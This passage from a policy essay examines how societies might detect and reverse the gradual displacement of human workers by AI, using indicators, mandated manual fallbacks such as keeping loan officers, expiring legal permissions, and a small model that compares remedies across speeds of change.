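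Gandhi and colleagues have tried it on one country, Australia, and on two dangers, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. They found gaps, including too few cybersecurity staff and a need for better medical stockpiles. They gave no overall score because they had no ideal level or comparable figures from other countries against which to judge Australia's preparedness. Recent data were also often hard to find.

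The framework does not yet measure displacement. It describes a country at one moment, but a slow loss shows up only in data collected over time, and both of its test cases are sudden attacks. Gandhi and colleagues suggest adding such data and extending the framework to over-reliance on AI and the loss of skills. Its categories would apply quite well to displacement. In lending, vulnerability could be the share of banks with no manual fallback, coping capacity could be the number of people who can still assess a loan, and adaptive capacity could be the rules that keep those people employed.

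Even good indicators only show that something is happening; they don't ensure a response. American economists had measured the China trade shock by 2013, but the tariffs came five years later. Indicators can also become misleading without people noticing once somebody has a reason to improve them. If regulators count the decisions that a person signs, a bank can score well by paying one employee to sign thousands a day.

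### Keeping the way back open

Collingridge advised expecting mistakes and preferring decisions whose errors people can find quickly and correct easily. If a society follows this advice, displacement has to go further before it becomes entrenched, so the society has more time to respond even if it responds no faster.

The rule that banks must handle one application in five by hand is an example. If a bank chooses those applications at random, it can compare its officers' decisions with the model's and find errors in both. The officers also stay in practice, which matters because the Polish endoscopists seemed to lose some of their skill within months of starting to use AI. If each officer can also train one newcomer a year, the bank can double its number of loan officers annually.

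| Officers kept | Years to return to 100 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 6.6 |
| 0 | No one left to teach |

Keeping 20 loan officers as a fallback costs a bank about a fifth of its old wage bill, and much of that money buys nothing if the model works well. A rival without a fallback could offer cheaper loans, so a regulator would have to require every bank to keep one, much as it requires banks to hold capital against losses. The requirement might still fail if banks met it with an annual test in which they switched the model off for a day and left the applications until the next morning instead of having the officers handle them.

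Legislators can build the same caution into a law by giving it an expiry date. Suppose a parliament lets a ministry use AI to decide benefit claims, but the permission lapses after five years. Supporters must then win a vote to keep the system. That helps people whose influence is shrinking, because they only need to block a renewal instead of passing a repeal.

The expiry date should apply to the permission, not to the protection. If the duty to keep human staff expired after five years, displaced people would have to win it again from a weaker position. An expiry date also needs a fallback. If the ministry has dismissed its caseworkers by year five, parliament will renew the permission because the alternative would be to leave claimants without a decision.

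If Gans's economic model is right, a society that preserves its ability to reverse AI adoption has less reason to adopt AI slowly. But reversing adoption doesn't undo every loss. A family that has spent ten years' savings after a lost career cannot recover those years of saving, even if the bank reopens its lending department.

### A slow, a middling and a very fast change

The table compares the remedies in the small model when displacement rises by 0.5, 9 and 30 points a year. As before, people notice displacement if it rises by 5 points within five years, it becomes entrenched at 50 points, and a response takes six years. At 30 points a year, displacement becomes entrenched after 20 months. The prepared rule has a fixed trigger at 5 points and takes one year to work.

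| Remedy | 0.5 points a year | 9 points a year | 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never noticed | 1 year late | 4.5 years late |
| Halve the speed | Never noticed | 4 years early | 3 years late |
| Halve the response time | Never noticed | 2 years early | 1.5 years late |
| Compare with fifty years ago | 84 years early | 1 year late | 4.5 years late |
| Raise entrenchment to 80 points | Never noticed | 2.3 years early | 3.5 years late |
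| Prepared rule | 89 years early | 4 years early | 6 months early |

If the change is already slow, spending money to slow it further would be a waste. A statistical office with long records is enough to detect it, and a legislature then has decades to work out what to do.

At the medium speed, any of several remedies would be enough, so the choice can depend on cost and on what a government is able to do. Of the general measures, halving the speed gains the most time, but it may need an agreement with other countries. Two extra years of the kind Amodei wants would also make a response that was a year late arrive a year early. A fallback is cheaper where only a few occupations are at risk, and a single country can require it.

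When the change is very fast, the same two years would still leave the response two and a half years late, and better records hardly help because everyone can already see what is happening. If both the speed of the change and the response time were halved, the response would arrive exactly at the moment of entrenchment. The prepared rule is the only option that arrives early, provided legislators pass it before the change begins.

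The prepared rule succeeds in every column partly because the model leaves out the rule's main difficulties. Because its trigger is fixed, the rule catches even a change that people would get used to. But no country has an agreed measure of displacement to base the trigger on, and legislators might weaken the rule before it took effect. For the slow change, fixing the details decades ahead would also be foolish.

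AI may change some occupations faster than others. In surgery, where regulators and insurers slow adoption, a government could only keep good records. In customer service, where a firm can change its staffing within a year, it could write a trigger for intervention and a manual fallback into law. If surgery changed faster than expected, the government could see this in the records and still respond, provided that hospitals had kept surgeons who could operate without AI.
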